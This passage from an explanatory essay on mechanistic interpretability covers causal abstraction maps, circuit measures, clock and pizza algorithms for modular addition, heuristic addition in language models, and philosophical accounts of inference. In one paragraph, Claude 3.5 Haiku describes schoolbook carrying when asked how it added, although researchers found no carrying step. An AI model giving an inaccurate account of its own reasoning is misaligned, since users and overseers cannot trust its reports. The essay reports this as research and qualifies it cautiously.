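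The algorithm's outputs are now built into the map. We could just as well have claimed that the network first computes *a* − *b* and then adds 2*b* + *c*. Replacing the difference in 1 + 2 + 4 with the one from 3 + 5 + 2 should then give −2 + 4 + 4 = 6, and a different map makes the same network output 6.

The theorem shows that such maps exist, but not that training can find them. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained maps for the Pythia language models, using sentences that introduce two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and end with "Kristi gave it to". The correct next word is "Juana". The proposed algorithm determines whether the giver was named first or second, then outputs the other name.

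Of the four model sizes tested, only the two larger ones (160 and 410 million weights) learned the task. Yet with nonlinear maps, the algorithm perfectly matched models of all four sizes when their weights were still random. This result goes further than the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. Perfect IIA on this task is therefore no evidence that a model runs the algorithm unless we know what kind of map produced it.

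The trained maps worked on new sentences with familiar names, but their accuracy was low on names that had not appeared in training. In another experiment, with small networks that compared pairs of inputs, one of three algorithms stayed at an IIA of about 0.5 even with a nonlinear map. Further tests suggested that the map wasn't powerful enough.

### Many explanations of one small network

Researchers can also find too many explanations without using elaborate maps. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a tiny network on XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs, *a* and *b*, is 1. Several algorithms can compute XOR. One checks that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Another checks separately whether only *a* is 1 and whether only *b* is 1.

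The network was small enough to search exhaustively, with two hidden layers of three neurons each. Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits, sets of the network's parts and connections, that computed XOR perfectly with everything else removed. They then interpreted the neurons in each circuit as logic gates and found an average of about 536 consistent interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

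They also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms and looking for neurons that could carry their intermediate results. They found 159 mappings with perfect IIA, some for each algorithm.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the search that began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 for the search that began with algorithms. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but the decrease levelled off after four gates.

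These totals exaggerate the problem for language models. XOR has only four inputs, apart from a little noise that Méloux and colleagues added, so there are few cases that could tell rival explanations apart. Some of the 159 mappings also place the same algorithm in different neurons, which may only mean that the network has spare copies. But the interchange test should at least distinguish between two different algorithms, and here both passed.

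Studies have looked for the same problem in language models. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in models from three families. Alternative explanations were common when a model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found several circuits for the same task in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion weights, but these circuits were interchangeable because they computed the same function. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) found circuits that were not interchangeable. These two studies may disagree because *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* varied the input texts, while *Explanation Multiplicity* varied seven choices in the analysis.

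How much this matters depends on how the rival explanations differ. If two circuits both include Texas as a step between Dallas and Austin, but use different neurons, the claim that the model takes that step can still be true. If only one of them includes Texas, we don't yet know whether the model takes that step.

Williams and colleagues reject the assumption that a network has one true division into parts, and recommend choosing a division that suits the purpose, such as predicting or controlling the model. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that each model has a unique underlying explanation, which a faithful account must match step by step. Williams and colleagues seem right about the level of detail, since a description in terms of neurons and one in terms of states and capitals can both be true. But our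 purpose doesn't affect whether the answer in a given run depends on the model's representation of Texas.

### What each restriction costs

The most common restriction is to allow only linear maps, in which each new number is a weighted sum of the old ones. In the largest Pythia model that Sutter and colleagues tested, the success of linear maps rose during training roughly in line with the model's own success at the task, as we would want. But if a network represents *a* + *b* nonlinearly, this restriction will make us reject the true claim that it represents *a* + *b*. Evidence suggests that some networks use nonlinear representations, including recurrent networks that store sequences.

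Linear maps can also confirm false claims, as the map from (*s*, *t*) to (*p*, *q*) did. Rotations are stricter, because they can't stretch or skew the activation. In that example, no swap of a single number after a rotation produces 12, and the highest possible answer is about 11.4. But if the network stored 10*s* instead of *s*, a suitable rotation would give the right answer for every pair of sums, after rounding to the nearest whole number.

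Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features* that this is a practical problem. They first imagine a language model with an extra neuron that is −1 for "man" and +1 for "woman" but has no outgoing connections, so the model works exactly as before. Another direction in the model's activations determines whether the next verb is "is" or "are". If we swap activations along a direction halfway between this one and the neuron's, the difference in gender changes the verb. The model then appears to have a rule that men take singular verbs and women plural ones.

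The illusion Makelov and colleagues described relied on a normally silent pathway, whereas this one relies on a pathway the model normally uses for something else. *Parasite Features* reports such false matches in real models, for grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. Researchers can expose these matches by making the two halves of the change separately. In the example with sums, changing *s* alone leaves the answer at 7 and changing *t* alone turns it into 12, so *t* accounts for the whole change. In a real network, however, researchers first have to find the two halves.

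Another option is to prefer the simplest map that works. In the Pythia experiments, an eight-layer map was nearly perfect throughout training, even when the weights were still random. Maps with one or two layers became perfect only later. We can therefore learn something about a network from how complex a map it requires. But nobody has a principled way to trade accuracy against complexity. If a linear map scores 0.85 and a two-layer map scores 0.97, we can't tell which describes the network better.

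Simplicity also did not single out one explanation of the XOR network. Méloux and colleagues ask whether one extra node is a good reason to dismiss an entirely different explanation. A more modest use of simplicity is to fit the same kind of map to an untrained network, as in the baseline for probes. If the untrained network scores an IIA of 0.95, a score of 0.97 is weak evidence that the trained network implements the algorithm.

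Researchers can also require the map to succeed on inputs not used to find it. The Pythia maps that failed on new names would not have met this requirement. Geiger and colleagues likewise think that the debate about which mappings to allow is best pursued through generalisation and prediction. Researchers have to set aside cases that differ in the right way, since new sentences with old names were not enough. A map may also fail on new cases because it had too little training data, even if the claim about the network is true. The requirement doesn't rule out every false match either, since the map to *p* and *q* works for all numbers, as does the probe that added *a* and *b* itself.

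Finally, researchers can begin with a theory of how networks encode information and allow only maps that fit it. Chalmers's demand for separate regions amounts to one such theory, and the restriction to linear maps relies on another. A good theory would justify the choice of map, but it needs independent evidence, and many of the methods that could provide that evidence already rely on assumptions about how networks encode information. Sutter and colleagues lean towards linear encoding because of their results, but acknowledge that they can't formally justify this preference.

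Until such a theory exists, researchers can at least state their assumptions, as *Position* (2026) urges. Patching assumes, among other things, that the patch doesn't activate a dormant pathway and that the parts under study account for every causal route to the answer. Researchers patched attention heads in GPT-2 small to find its circuit for completing sentences like the one about Juana and Kristi, but *Position* notes that they never stated that the circuit covered every route.

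## Checking that the explanation covers the whole mechanism

Researchers who have found one route by which a model gets from Dallas to Austin may have missed another that contributes more to its answer. To check, they need to know what a full explanation would contain. Philosophers of science have studied this question mainly in biology, where researchers also take apart systems that nobody designed.

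### What a mechanistic explanation contains

*Thinking About Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) defines a mechanism as entities and activities organised so that they regularly lead from a starting condition to an end result. When one nerve cell signals to another, the entities include the two cells, the molecules that carry the signal and the receptors. The first cell releases the molecules, which drift across a gap and bind to the receptors. Organisation matters because the cells have to be close together and the steps happen in order.

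The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) points out that every mechanism is a mechanism for some phenomenon, and that the phenomenon determines what belongs to the mechanism. If the phenomenon is that a model completes the Dallas prompt with "Austin", the parts might be attention heads and neurons, and their activities might include moving information about Dallas to the last word. A component that only affects whether the model writes a full stop afterwards does not belong to this mechanism.

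If we draw a mechanism as A → B → C, we must be able to say what happens at each arrow. Machamer and colleagues call a description with gaps a *sketch*. A *schema* also omits details, but scientists know how to fill them in. In 1953, for example, the biochemist Paul Zamecnik drew a diagram of how cells make proteins. It showed where the energy came from and where assembly took place, but it had no step that put the amino acids in the right order, so it was a sketch.

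For one step in his 1954 diagram, James Watson proposed that RNA contains holes of different shapes, each of which fits one amino acid. This would have worked, but it turned out to be false, because the RNA where proteins are assembled was too similar across species to account for their different proteins. An explanation with no gaps can therefore still describe only how the mechanism might have worked.

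"Dallas → Texas → Austin" is only a sketch of a mechanism until someone explains what the model does at each arrow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that scientists often use words such as "activate" and "inhibit" to stand in for an unknown process. Descriptions of language models often use "retrieves" in the same way.

Franklin-Hall (2016), in *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, objects that the requirements philosophers have proposed do not separate good explanations from plainly inadequate ones that also mention parts and activities. Tests that can fail partly answer this objection.

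### Changing the part and changing the whole

In 2007, Carl Craver proposed such a test for whether something is a working part of a mechanism, called *mutual manipulability*. It has three conditions:

1. The candidate is inside the system.
2. Changing what the candidate does changes what the whole system does.
3. Changing what the whole system does changes what the candidate does.

We can test the second condition on the Texas state by replacing it with the California state and checking whether the answer changes. We can test the third by changing "Dallas" to "Oakland" in the prompt and checking whether the state changes from Texas to California. Machine B's switch, which only accompanies the answer, meets the third condition but fails the second.

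Critics object that the test makes no sense as a test of causation. To show that one thing causes another, we have to change the first without directly changing the second, but we can't change a whole without changing its parts. *A Note on Constitutive Relevance in Mechanisms* attributes this argument to a 2017 paper by Baumgartner and Casini. Craver, Glennan and Povich responded in 2021 by treating the test as evidence for a simpler claim, that the part lies on a causal path between the system's input and its output. This works well for language models, because replacing "Dallas" with "Oakland" changes the input.

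The test can show that a part belongs to the mechanism without showing what it contributes. Machine C's Texas switch passes, for example, even though it plays no role in choosing the city. The test can also miss working parts, because removing one may have no effect if a backup takes over. Craver offered the conditions only as sufficient, so something can fail them and still be part of the mechanism.

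### Three measures for circuits

Mutual manipulability applies to one part at a time. To judge a whole circuit, researchers often use three measures from *Interpretability in the Wild*, the 2022 study that found the GPT-2 small circuit for sentences like the one about Juana and Kristi. Let M be the whole model, C the circuit, and F(X) the average lead of the correct answer when the parts in X work normally and all others are held at their average values.

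- *Faithfulness*: F(C) is close to F(M), so the circuit does about as well alone as the whole model does.
- *Completeness*: for every set K of parts in the circuit, F(C without K) is close to F(M without K), so damage has the same effect on both.
- *Minimality*: for every part v in the circuit, there is some set K of other parts such that removing v after K makes a large difference to the circuit, so no part is idle.

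In an invented example, part T of a model finds Texas, part U goes from Texas to Austin, and part S is a shortcut from "Dallas" and "capital" to "Austin". The model's other parts make no difference to the answer.

| Parts that work normally | Lead of "Austin" |
|---|---|
| Whole model | 5.0 |
| Only T and U | 4.8 |
| Whole model except T | 4.5 |
| Only U | 0 |

A circuit made of T and U recovers 4.8 of the 5 points, so it is 96% faithful. But it is far from complete. Removing T reduces the circuit's lead to 0 but leaves the model's at 4.5 because of the shortcut.

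Adding S makes the circuit complete. Removing S alone lowers the lead only from 5 to 4.8, but if we have already removed T, removing S lowers it from 4.5 to 0. This is why the definition of minimality lets us remove other parts before testing a given part.

The circuit in GPT-2 small contained 26 attention heads and recovered 87% of the model's lead. Those heads form about 67 million subsets, so researchers test completeness on only a sample and can miss a subset that would reveal a shortcut.

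These measures also concern only outputs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish *behavioural* faithfulness, where the explanation and the model give the same outputs, from *explanatory* faithfulness, where each step of the explanation also matches the model's activations at the corresponding layer. Researchers have come closest to explanatory faithfulness with a small network that does addition.

### Addition on a clock face

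Adding modulo 12 is like working out the time on a clock, where seven hours after 10 o'clock is 5 o'clock. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113. They used 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs for training, and the network eventually answered almost all the others correctly. They then worked out its method, which has three steps:

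1. The network turns each number into an angle. It represents *a* by cos(w*a*) and sin(w*a*), the coordinates of a point on a circle, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number.
2. It adds the angles without ever computing them, using two identities from trigonometry:

   cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

   sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

3. It gives each possible answer *c* the score

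   cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc),

   which reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is correct.

We can work through 10 + 7 on a twelve-hour clock, where each hour is 30°. The angle for 10 is 300°, with a cosine of 0.5 and a sine of −0.866. The angle for 7 is 210°, with a cosine of −0.866 and a sine of −0.5. The identities give

cosine of the sum = (0.5)(−0.866) − (−0.866)(−0.5) = −0.866

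sine of the sum = (−0.866)(−0.866) + (0.5)(−0.5) = 0.5.

These are the coordinates of 150°, which is 5 o'clock. The total of 510° is the same point on the circle as 150°, so the network doesn't need a separate step for taking the remainder. In the third step, 5 scores 1, its neighbours 4 and 6 score 0.87, and 11, on the opposite side, scores −1.

With 113 numbers on the circle, neighbours are much harder to tell apart. If k = 1, the correct answer scores 1 and the next number scores 0.998. The network solves this by adding the scores from five circles, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five counted equally, the correct answer would score 5 and its neighbours about −2.

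### What ties each step to the weights

Nanda and colleagues found evidence for each step in a different place:

| Step | Where it happens | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Turn numbers into angles | Embedding weights | Only 6 of 56 possible frequencies are present to a significant degree, and later parts use 5 of them |
| Add the angles | Attention and multi-layer perceptron | In the ten directions that the output weights read, 93–98% of the variation fits the sine or cosine of w(a + b) |
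| Score the answers | Output weights | The sines and cosines of the five frequencies reproduce these weights with an error below 0.55% |

Removing every frequency except these five from the network's final scores reduced its error by 70%, so the other frequencies had been slightly harming its performance. Removing any one of the five made the error much larger. Removing the ten directions from the perceptron's activations made the network perform worse than if it had given every number the same probability.

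Even this explanation has a gap in its second step, because the identities require multiplication. Attention can do some of it, but the neurons can only add up weighted inputs and replace negative totals with zero. Nanda and colleagues fitted formulas containing products of sines and cosines to 433 of the 512 neurons, and replacing these neurons with the formulas raised the network's error by only 3%. The formulas describe what the neurons output, but not how they produce products without multiplying their inputs together.

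The network's training was another case of grokking, and it shows why finding a mechanism isn't enough. The network memorised answers for the first 1,400 passes through the training data. It built the clock between passes 1,400 and 9,400, but the memorised answers interfered with its answers to new sums until the memorisation disappeared after pass 9,400. A researcher who looked just before pass 9,400 could have found a clock in a network that still failed at new sums.

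### The same task by another method

A network can place numbers on a circle without using the clock method, which adds their angles. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to add modulo 59. They fixed the attention in one transformer so that it always treated both numbers alike. This network averaged the two points on the circle instead.

In our example, the points for 10 and 7 are (0.5, −0.866) and (−0.866, −0.5). The point halfway between them is (−0.183, −0.683), at an angle of 255°. Doubling that angle gives 510°, which is the same as 150°, or 5 o'clock again. The midpoint for 2 + 3 is in the opposite direction, at 75°, and doubling this also gives 150°. All pairs with the same answer therefore have midpoints on one line through the centre. The lines for different answers divide the disc into slices, which is why Zhong and colleagues call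 the method "pizza".

The neurons can approximately double the angle without multiplying, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. But the method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. On a clock, the midpoints for 1 + 7 and 2 + 8 are both at the centre, so the method can't distinguish the first answer, 8, from the second, 10. In general, the pizza's score is the clock's score multiplied by |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, which shrinks as the two numbers approach opposite sides.

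This difference lets us tell the methods apart even when both networks answer every question correctly. The score of the correct answer depended strongly on a − b in the network with fixed attention, but not in the one with ordinary attention. The pizza method uses only the average of the two numbers' representations, so the same small change to either one should have the same effect on the scores. The similarity between these effects was 99% with fixed attention and 33% with ordinary attention.

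When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in the first network, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in its scores. The network wasn't using the clock, but the clock formula still explained about 75%, so a formula's fit can seem high until we compare it with a rival's.

That experiment also shows how much an explanation can miss if it covers only one circle. The network with fixed attention was right 32.8% of the time with one circle, 91.4% with three and 100% with six. The last three circles worked best for the pairs where the first three did worst. Other networks combined the clock and pizza algorithms, and many did not arrange the numbers in circles.

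*Clock* and *pizza* are different algorithms, but *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that one abstract algorithm underlies the various solutions. This is compatible with Zhong and colleagues' findings if the abstract algorithm leaves out how the networks combine the two numbers. In that case, however, we couldn't use it to predict that one network will struggle with 1 + 7.

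A mechanism can also look messy because researchers describe it in the wrong terms. Earlier studies concluded that networks multiply modulo a prime by a less orderly method that uses all frequencies. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) finds that the networks turn multiplication into addition and then use a clock. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3<sup>2</sup> and 6 is 3<sup>3</sup>, so 2 × 6 is 3<sup>2+3</sup> = 3<sup>5</sup>, which leaves a remainder of 5. When we arrange the numbers by these exponents, only a few frequencies remain.

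### Ordinary addition in language models

Ordinary sums don't wrap around, so a language model also has to compute roughly how large the answer is. Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 and found several parallel paths. One estimated the sum at around 92. Another used the last digits, 6 and 9, to compute the answer's last digit, 5. Beckmann and Queloz describe a further path for the same sum that gives the last two digits, 95.

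The estimate and the last digit would be enough to determine the answer. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, and any estimate between 90 and 100 would give the same result. An estimate of 89 would give 85.

When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. They found no carrying step in its computation. The model had presumably learned to explain sums from text written by people, and had separately learned to do them during training. However, Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so its failure to find a step doesn't prove that the step is absent.

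They did find that the part for adding a 6 and a 9 also works outside written sums, such as when the model predicts the year of a journal article from its volume number. This is evidence of a causal common factor, since a list of memorised sums would not help the model complete a citation.

Other studies disagree about how to describe what such paths do. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin and colleagues concluded that language models add with a "bag of heuristics". They found a small share of neurons that each respond to a simple pattern, such as one of the numbers falling within a certain range, and raise the scores of answers that fit it. Together, these neurons accounted for most of the models' accuracy on arithmetic.

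*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) describes a more orderly mechanism. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized models represent numbers on a helix, which combines circles with a straight line for size. They argued that the models use a version of the clock to turn the helix positions of *a* and *b* into the position of *a* + *b*, and supported this with interventions. But they could not isolate the multiplication that the trigonometric identities require, so this account has the same gap as the one for the small network.

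The two accounts may partly describe the same neurons. A neuron that responds to every number ending in 5 has a response that repeats every ten numbers, so we can call it either a last-digit heuristic or part of a circle. The accounts differ more clearly on how the computation is organised. If the model builds one representation of a + b and then reads the answer from it, replacing that representation should change the answer's size and last digit together. If separate heuristics each contribute directly to the choice of answer, we should be able to change the last digit without changing the size.

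Later in 2025, Merullo and colleagues separated weights that matter across many inputs from weights that matter only for a few. Removing the second kind impaired verbatim recitation and factual recall but largely spared logical reasoning. Beckmann and Queloz take this as support for the view that models mix general mechanisms with narrow ones. The removal also impaired arithmetic. This fits the bag of heuristics better than one general procedure for adding, although a general procedure used only for sums could also depend on specialised weights.

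### Whether many heuristics can implement addition

Beckmann and Queloz distinguish three grades of understanding. A model has *conceptual* understanding when one internal feature unites the different ways something can appear, as when the same feature responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. It has *state-of-the-world* understanding when it connects such features into facts and keeps track of changes. It has *principled* understanding when a compact circuit replaces memorised facts with the rule that connects them.

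They place the modular addition network in the highest grade because it computes sums that were not in its training data from a principle that also covers the sums that were. They are more doubtful about ordinary language models, which they call a "motley mix" of mechanisms. A good circuit in these models can operate alongside memorised answers and shallow shortcuts, which may determine the output instead, so past success gives us less reason to trust the next answer.

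One objection to the claim that heuristics can implement addition is that none of them adds on its own. One estimates, another handles last digits, and there is no guarantee that together they cover every sum. The Othello model's local rules raise the same doubt, and Millière and Buckner treat them as evidence that the model lacks a single consistent algorithm for the board.

A pocket calculator adds whole numbers although no single part of it does, and the schoolbook method relies on a memorised table of 100 single-digit sums. Beckmann and Queloz acknowledge that even the modular addition network combines five calculations, none of which is reliable alone. Such a combination still counts as addition if there is a reason it gives the right answer. An estimate less than 5 away from the true sum, together with the correct last digit, always determines the answer. A model that computes both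 and uses them together therefore implements addition, though not by the method it reports.

The rule the model implements may still be narrower than the schoolbook rule, which works for numbers of any length. Two-digit numbers add up to at most 198, so an estimate within 5 of the largest sum has to be accurate to about 2.5%. For six-digit numbers, it would have to be accurate to about 0.00025%. A model that relied on only these two paths would therefore tend to get the first and last digits of long sums right and the middle digits wrong. Missing a carry in the schoolbook method would instead make one digit too low by exactly 1.

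## Deciding whether a rule-governed step is an inference

A thermostat follows a rule. It turns on the heating when the temperature drops below 19°C, and an engineer can open it and find the part responsible. But few people would say the thermostat infers that the room needs heating. So even when researchers have shown that a model gets from premises to a conclusion by following a rule, we can still ask whether it inferred the conclusion.

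Philosophers disagree about what else inference requires. Some accounts exclude every machine, while others include many animals and probably most neural networks that generalise.

### Taking the premises to support the conclusion

*What is inference?* (Boghossian, 2012) starts with an ordinary case. A man wakes up, remembers that it rained last night, and knows that if it rained, the streets are wet. He concludes that the streets are wet and chooses his shoes accordingly.

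An inference requires more than one thought causing another. Boghossian imagines a depressive who, whenever he thinks "I am having so much fun", goes on to think that there is so much suffering in the world. The first thought directly causes the second, but he doesn't infer the second from the first. According to Boghossian, he fails the *taking condition*, which says that a thinker must take the premises to support the conclusion and draw the conclusion because of that.

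The condition also explains why some inferences seem impossible. Boghossian assumes that Fermat's Last Theorem follows from the basic axioms of arithmetic, so anyone who jumped straight from the axioms to the theorem would end up with a true belief. Yet an ordinary person doesn't seem able to infer the theorem this way. Boghossian suggests this is because nobody can see that the axioms support the theorem without the proof.

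The main objection is that the condition demands too much. If taking is a belief about premises and conclusions, a child playing hide-and-seek would need the concepts of premise and conclusion to work out where a friend is hiding.

Animal behavior can also be hard to classify. A nesting piping plover lures predators away by pretending to have a broken wing, but it stops doing this for a particular animal that has proved harmless. The philosopher Hilary Kornblith counts this as reasoning because the bird combines what it sees with what it remembers.

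People also seem to make inferences unconsciously. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's *Inferential Transitions* describes a 2012 experiment by Reverberi and colleagues on modus ponens, the rule that leads from "P" and "if P then Q" to "Q". People read a sentence of the form "if P then Q" for 2.5 seconds. P then appeared for 50 milliseconds, masked so that they didn't consciously see it, and this made Q easier for them to process. But when Q appeared instead, P became no easier to process. People had just read both P and Q in the conditional, and associations normally work in both directions, so the one-way effect suggests that they were applying the rule.

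In a later paper, *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference* (2018), Boghossian replies by narrowing the subject to inferences for which we can hold a thinker responsible. Machines don't infer in this sense because we don't hold them responsible for their reasoning, though we may blame their designers or users. He also excludes animals and the unconscious processing behind vision, but he includes children, because taking can be tacit. For example, someone who has learned to use a phone no longer thinks about the instructions, but they still guide her, and she can try to recall them when something goes wrong.

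Boghossian accepts that what we call inference in animals and machines may well be real processing that responds to content. He denies only that it is the kind of inference we use to judge how rational someone is. Interpretability researchers can therefore test little of his account, since finding a circuit would not show that a model is responsible for its conclusions.

Other philosophers reject the taking condition even for people. Boghossian thinks that automatic processes below awareness cannot explain conscious reasoning. Wright (2012) agrees that this follows from the condition, but concludes that we should drop it. Smithies, in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, argues that the condition cannot plausibly explain all the knowledge we ordinarily gain by inference, and that we don't need it to understand what inference is.

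### The tortoise's extra premises

It is also hard to say how taking could lead a thinker to a conclusion. Suppose it is the belief that if the premises are true, then so is the conclusion. In 1895 Lewis Carroll published a dialogue between Achilles and a tortoise that shows why adding this belief doesn't help. We can retell it with the wet streets:

1. There was rain overnight.
2. If there was rain overnight, the streets are wet.

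The tortoise accepts both premises but not the conclusion that the streets are wet. Achilles asks it to accept another premise:

3. If 1 and 2 are true, the streets are wet.

The tortoise agrees, but still doesn't accept that the streets are wet. Achilles therefore needs a fourth premise, "If 1, 2 and 3 are true, the streets are wet", and then a fifth. However many premises he adds, the tortoise can accept them all and still not accept the conclusion. At some point a thinker has to draw the conclusion from the premises without relying on a further premise that the step is allowed.

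The same is true of a neural network. If researchers found an activation that represented modus ponens, something would still have to apply it to the premises. If applying it required another activation that represented how to apply the rule, something would have to apply that one too. At least one rule must therefore be built into the weights, as the rule for carrying is built into a calculator's wiring.

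Boghossian now thinks he can avoid the regress. He compares taking to a tennis player's intention to hit a backhand if the ball comes to the left. The player doesn't have to infer anything from this intention to act on it. That seems right, but it means the intention triggers the stroke directly. If a mental state can do that, it is unclear why the premises couldn't trigger the conclusion directly, without any taking.

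### Logical rules for sentence-like states

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think that premises can do this. They call the result a *bare inferential transition* and contrast it with association.

Many people think of "pepper" when they hear "salt" because they have often met the two words together. That association doesn't help them work out what should follow "bread". Modus ponens, by contrast, applies whatever the premises are about. Boghossian gives the example "If x is a Malament-Hogarth space-time, then it has no Cauchy surface." Someone who doesn't know what these terms mean, but is told that a particular space-time is Malament-Hogarth, can still conclude that it has no Cauchy surface.

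Associations and inferences also change in different ways. Hearing "salt" many times without "pepper" weakens the association, but a good argument that the two are unrelated does not. If we learned that bananas are really red, we would stop inferring that something is yellow from the fact that it is a banana.

A transition from one state to another is a bare inferential transition if it meets three conditions:

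- Both states have parts arranged as in a sentence.
- A logical rule built into the system leads from states with the first arrangement to states with the second, whatever the parts are about. Only logical words such as "if" and "not" have a fixed meaning in the rule.
- No other factor is responsible for the transition.

A sentence such as "Bananas are often yellow" has a correct division into words, and a fragment that ignores it, such as "nas a", means nothing. Any piece of a picture of a banana still shows part of the scene, so the picture has no correct division into parts.

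One objection is that these conditions exclude some good inferences, such as the one from "the apple is red" to "the apple is coloured". The arrangement of the parts doesn't guarantee that conclusion, since "the apple is square" has the same arrangement but doesn't imply that the apple is coloured. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum reply that the step is an inference only if the thinker also uses the thought that red things are coloured, which makes it a case of modus ponens. Otherwise, they say, it is an association, and repeated experience of one idea without the other should weaken it.

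The requirement of sentence-like parts is harder to apply to language models, because a single activation can mix several parts that a later layer can still recover, as in Smolensky's scheme. Whether recoverable parts are enough depends on a debate about mental representation that Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum set aside.

### Computations that work for any content

Shea (2021), in *Moving beyond content-specific computation in artificial neural networks*, draws a distinction that doesn't depend on sentences or logic. A computation is *content-specific* if it is reliable only because of the particular things its inputs and outputs represent. For example, going directly from "Fido is a dog" to "Fido barks" is reliable only because dogs bark, so the same step can't be used to work out whether parrots fly.

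A *non-content-specific* computation works the same way whatever its inputs represent. If a system uses one to go from "All men are mortal" and "Socrates is a man" to "Socrates is mortal", it should also go from "All meerkats are skittish" and "Oleg is a meerkat" to "Oleg is skittish". The computation doesn't have to apply a rule of logic. Some networks measure how similar a new situation is to each situation in their memory, using the same procedure for every pair.

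Shea expects most steps that an ordinary deep network learns to be content-specific. The way a network recognises pictures of trains is a poor guide to how it should recognise cherries. But networks can also learn procedures that are not content-specific, and Millière and Buckner count the network that traced chains of assignments as a clear case.

Shea's distinction would be too broad as a definition of inference, though he doesn't offer it as one. It would count a thermostat as making inferences, because the thermostat uses the same procedure to compare the temperature with the setting whatever the two numbers are. The distinction also depends on the level of description. Every network multiplies and adds in the same way at the level of single units, whatever it is processing, so Shea applies the distinction to whole patterns of activation. The distinction is useful to researchers because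 they can test for it by changing what the premises are about while keeping their form.

### Buckner's lower bound

In 2019 Buckner proposed a lower bound for inference, meant to include flexible thinking in animals without language. As Millière and Buckner describe it, a reasoner can categorise things by their similarity, using representations such as mental maps, and can rely on rules of thumb that work well in its environment rather than formal logic. The plover might qualify if it recognises an approaching animal as a harmless kind and acts accordingly.

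*Inference in (neuro)cognitive systems* (2025) defends a similarly minimal view. It defines inferences as transitions between representations that we can evaluate as rational or not, and counts speed and economy among the things that make an inference rational.

Buckner's lower bound for inference requires a language model to use procedures that respond to structure and extend to new cases, so retrieving a memorised answer doesn't count. But almost any network that generalises well will meet this requirement, so calling its steps inferences adds little to what we already knew from testing it on new cases.

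| Account | What the states inside the network must be like | How one state must lead to another |
|---|---|---|
| Boghossian | Beliefs, plus a state of taking the premises to support the conclusion | The taking must help produce the conclusion, in a thinker responsible for it |
| Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum | Parts arranged as in a sentence | By a built-in logical rule that responds to this arrangement |
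| Shea (non-content-specific computation) | Representations of any kind | By a procedure that works the same way whatever they represent |
| Buckner's lower bound | Representations of any kind, including maps | By a procedure that responds to structure and extends to new cases |

### A circuit for syllogisms

In *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024) looked for a content-independent rule inside GPT-2 medium, an early language model with 345 million weights. They gave it syllogisms such as "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are" and checked whether the model gave C a higher probability than B.

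Of the 270 syllogisms, 90 used random letters, 90 used words and had true premises, and 90 used words and had false premises. One from the last group was "All pilots are people. All people are blond. Therefore, all pilots are".

To find the circuit, they replaced the second B with a new letter, so that the premises no longer connected. They then restored activations from the original run to see which ones brought back the lead of C over B. The model seems to work in four stages:

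1. Early attention heads favour B, because "A are" was followed by B in the first premise.
2. When the model reaches the second B, other heads detect that it is a repeat.
3. A head in layer 11 brings this information to the position of C and lowers the score of B.
4. Later heads carry C to the end of the text, where it becomes the answer.

Keeping only the heads in this circuit, with all the others fixed at their average, fully restored the model's lead for C on the syllogisms with letters. Removing the circuit's heads reduced the lead. Both results held when Kim and colleagues used numbers instead of letters, or wrote "Each A is B" instead of "All A are B".

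This is good evidence that the procedure doesn't depend on particular letters, but it isn't yet evidence of a logical rule. The test only measures whether the model prefers C to B, and "all A are B" also follows from the premises, since it is one of them. The circuit stops the model from repeating a premise, which is different from preventing an invalid conclusion.

A better test would use an invalid argument that repeats a word in the same place as the valid syllogism does, such as "Some cats are pets. Some pets are dogs. Therefore, some cats are". A circuit that works as described should therefore favour "dogs". Kim and colleagues scored the model only on valid forms, so we don't know whether it would.

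Its results on those forms also suggest a narrow rule. Guessing would be right half the time. GPT-2 medium was right 67% of the time on the form above, and its accuracy on all fifteen valid forms ranged from 4% to 84%. For "All A are B. No C are B. Therefore, no A are", it preferred C in only 8% of cases and otherwise favoured B, which contradicts the first premise.

In that example both premises end with the repeated term, and the model scored 24% or less on all four forms with this structure. The circuit suggests that this is because GPT-2 can use only the text up to each position. C comes before the second B, so at C the model can't yet detect that B is repeated.

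### What happened with words

The circuit alone still recovered much of the model's performance when the premises were true. When they were false, removing the circuit again made the model worse, but the circuit alone could not restore the lead. Kim and colleagues suggest that beliefs stored in other attention heads interfere with the circuit, and Millière and Buckner say that conflicting world knowledge can override it.

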